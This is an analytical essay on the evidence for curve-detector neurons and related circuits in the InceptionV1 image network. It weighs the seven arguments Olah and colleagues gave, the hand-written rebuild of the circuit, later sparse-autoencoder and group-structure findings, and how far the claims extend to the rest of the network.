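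The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve could shift the neurons' response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the neurons "fragile" and expected that changes to individual pixels could have an even larger effect. The label "curve detector" therefore describes how the neurons respond to ordinary images, and someone could probably fool them deliberately.

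For the fourth argument, joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one of the detectors. As it stopped firing, the detector for the next orientation started. Ten neurons that each happened to respond to some curved object would be unlikely to fire in such a regular sequence. But the test can't reveal an unrelated second cause of firing, because it begins with images the neurons already respond to.

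Olah and colleagues wrote that the family of curve detectors covers the full range of orientations. The more detailed plots in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The article partly explains these gaps by noting that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations, help fill them.

### How the network builds them

The fifth argument is that researchers can read a method for detecting curves from the neuron's incoming weights. A detector in mixed3b receives positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The whole pattern rotates with the detector's orientation. The weights would probably not look like this if the neuron only seemed to respond to curves because of the test images chosen. But the argument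 depends on having labelled the earlier neurons correctly, and there are many small weights that Olah and colleagues did not understand.

Small weights usually matter little, but they can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curve detector has 20 weights of 0.5 and 500 weights that are randomly 0.01 or −0.01, and that all the earlier neurons have an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 10, while the small ones mostly cancel out and typically contribute about 0.2 in either direction. But an unusual image that activated only the 250 or so neurons with small positive weights would contribute 2.5, which might be enough to make the detector fire without a curve.

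The sixth argument is that later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as one would expect. This is evidence against the response to curves being a by-product that the rest of the network does not use. On its own, this argument is probably the weakest of the seven, because it relies on the labels of the later neurons. A researcher who already believes in curve detectors may be quicker to see a circle in an ambiguous picture.

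The seventh argument is the most impressive. The researchers tried to rebuild the detectors from their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained weights. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) said that a small Python program had filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones on synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations.

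The hand-written version of the circuit shows that the researchers' account is enough to produce most of this behaviour. If the account had left out an essential step, the replacement wouldn't have worked, whereas the same gap in a plausible explanation could go unnoticed. The trained network could still use another mechanism as well, since two different sets of weights can respond similarly to the same drawings.

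The hand-written detectors also match the originals most closely where the task is easiest, and they lack the originals' tolerance for different colours and textures. In his list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda wrote that putting the hand-coded neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. But the list also includes the questions of how much performance a hand-coded version could recover and whether someone could add colour.

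The figure of 50,000 parameters overstates the achievement, because many of the weights are rotated copies of the same few patterns. Someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the others. Nanda suggested looking for similar symmetries in the later layers of image networks, where researchers can't expect anything as simple as rotation.

Even all seven arguments together can't exclude a rare second cause of firing. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this and concluded only that any other stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect. If a labeller checks 100 random images from one band of activations and finds no exceptions, exceptions could still make up about 3 per cent of that band. Exceptions that rare hardly affect a claim about what a neuron does with ordinary photographs, but they matter a great deal to someone looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker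 has trained into a model, because the attacker would make the trigger rare on purpose. Casper thought that studies like these should have gone on to tests such as finding backdoors.

### What later researchers found

The curve detectors have held up well in later studies, but the description of them has changed. The sparse autoencoder Gorton used to fill the gaps also recovered features that closely match the known neurons. It split one double curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The leftover shrank and the two single-curve features grew, as expected if Gorton was right. Gorton presented these results as examples and did not claim to have shown systematically that they were typical.

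Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and questioned whether the curve detectors are separate features at all. Cammarata was one of the co-authors. A simplified version of their idea is that a layer can represent a curve's orientation θ as a point on a circle, with the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. A neuron that prefers the orientation φ then needs only a weighted sum of the two coordinates, minus a threshold c:

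activation = max(0, cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ − c) = max(0, cos(θ − φ) − c)

Ten neurons with ten values of φ would pass all the rotation tests and look like ten detectors, though each would represent part of the same circle.

To look for such a structure, Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose units are groups of directions rather than single directions. One group of 16 directions responded to curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's output traced a closed loop more complicated than a circle. A pattern that repeats once per turn accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, one that repeats twice for 18 per cent, and one that repeats three times for 12 per cent. Enough repeating patterns can fit any loop, so they also ran a random baseline, which looked very different from the group's result. They think the pattern that repeats twice explains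 why some curve neurons respond to two orientations 180 degrees apart.

In their view, the neurons and Gorton's features both give a "fractured view" of one continuous object. The network still contains ten neurons that fire for curves, and later layers still use their activations, so the existence claim still holds. The bigger problem is for the first claim of *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions, because in the field's best-studied example the feature seems to be a loop, and each direction captures only part of it. The seven arguments were unlikely to reveal this, because they tested whether the neurons detect curves and rested on the assumption that the neuron was the right unit to study.

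### The dog-head circuit

Olah and colleagues presented much less evidence for their dog-head circuit, which has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. They thought that feature visualization and dataset examples together made "quite a strong argument" that a neuron responds to dog heads in any pose. They wrote that a 3D model could supply synthetic heads at different angles, but that such methods take a lot of effort for abstract features. They relied more on the weights, which showed, for example, that the detectors for a head with a neck are wired to respond when the head is on the correct side.

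The label "dog head" has plausible alternatives. In his 2020 talk, Olah asked how anyone could know that neuron 4b:409 wasn't a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector of some fur texture found only on heads. He answered with a feature visualization that combined a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. This makes both alternatives less likely, but it doesn't show how the neuron responds to a snout alone. For curves, the researchers investigated the corresponding question by drawing angles and gradually rounding them.

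The best additional evidence comes from the same talk, in which Olah reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. *Zoom In* had promised this kind of test for the circuit, and the result suggests that the right-facing pathway matters to the network's answers. To interpret it fully, we would need to know how often the network made the mistake, whether it still classified left-facing animals correctly, and what happened when the researchers removed some other neuron. Olah also wrote "animals" rather than "dogs", which may be loose wording or may mean that the label "dog" is too narrow.

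Olah and colleagues admitted that some parts of the head bypass the left and right pathways and reach the later neurons more directly. They planned a full article on the circuit, but the thread's contents page doesn't list one. Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misread the third main circuit, which spreads a car feature over dog neurons. *Zoom In* presented all three circuits in a similar style, so readers could not have told from the pictures which interpretations would hold up.

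### From ten neurons to a whole network

*Curve Detectors* has a modest main aim. Cammarata and his co-authors wrote that persuading sceptics "that at least curve detectors exist" would be a substantial step forward. They achieved this, and choosing which neurons to study doesn't weaken the claim that curve detectors exist.

Olah and colleagues went beyond that claim in several places. They took their examples from InceptionV1 but wrote that they believed their claims "hold generally". They also said that all seven techniques "can also be used", with some tweaking, on neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse detail, and concluded that "these arguments collectively provide strong support" for that description. Saying that the techniques can be used on these neurons doesn't show what the results would be, though the thread did later publish a full article on them. They were more careful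 elsewhere, warning before they introduced polysemantic neurons that their essay might be giving an "overly rosy picture", and writing only that circuits could "perhaps" become a foundation for interpretability.

Studying these ten neurons in depth did not show how many others researchers could explain as well. In his 2020 talk, Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. Critics found this sort of number missing from the articles, but it has no stated rule for what counts as understanding a neuron. It can't mean that 3,000 neurons had passed seven tests, since the team had spent months on ten. *Zoom In* claims that the typical neuron is understandable, but by Olah's count the team understood fewer than a third of them. Although the team may simply not have reached the other 7,000, any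 claim about them was an extrapolation.

*Curve Detectors* reports that the basics of the curve neurons were clear "at our first glance", and that months of work mostly confirmed and deepened this impression. This offers a reason to trust first impressions of other neurons too, but one confirmed case is weak evidence that first impressions are usually right, and the same article has a counterexample. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with some confusing extra responses, until dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. A fairer test would be to write down first impressions of 50 random neurons and then study each one closely.

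The studies also leave open whether other networks build curve detectors in the same way. Researchers had seen similar neurons in several image models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they hadn't shown that the same weights form in each. The curve project was meant to produce three publications, on behaviour, circuits and a comparison of models, but only the first two appear in the thread. Olah pointed out in his talk that some networks, such as those trained to play Atari games, seem to learn few features that people can recognize.

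Casper judged the curve work unusually favourably. He called it "particularly thorough" and thought it left little room for plausible doubt about how this part of the network works. But he objected that detecting curves is a very simple task, so success at it is little evidence that the method can find dangerous faults in an advanced system. Cammarata and his co-authors, by contrast, described detecting curves across a wide variety of natural images as a hard and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision.

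Both descriptions are fair, because they apply to different parts of the work. The hand-written version falls short of the original on the hard part, which is coping with the colours, textures and clutter of real photographs. The researchers had most success in rebuilding the response to clean curves by orientation and radius, which is closer to the simple task that Casper had in mind. For both parts, a person can say in advance what a curve detector should do and draw the test images, which is harder to do for deception or for a fault that nobody has thought of.

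Curves may also be an easy case because the network relies on them heavily. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that curve detectors hold up to "extremely rigorous investigation", but he also suggested that especially common and important features get their own neurons, while rarer or less important ones share neurons. Clear-cut curves are rare in photographs, but later layers use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. If Olah is right, methods that study neurons one at a time will work best on features the network relies on heavily, such as curves, and worst on the rare or minor ones that share neurons, where he worried that behaviour could go unnoticed. Bozoukov similarly writes that polysemantic neurons limited early circuits work on the later layers of InceptionV1.

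Much of the later research has returned to the early layers. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) introduced a tool for analyzing how a layer's activations change when an image is rotated or reflected, and applied it to mixed3b because earlier researchers had already described that layer so well. Fel and colleagues similarly began with curves because they could check their method against a known answer. This is a sensible way to test a new tool, but it also means that evidence about these ten neurons keeps growing while most of the other neurons in InceptionV1 have never received comparable attention.
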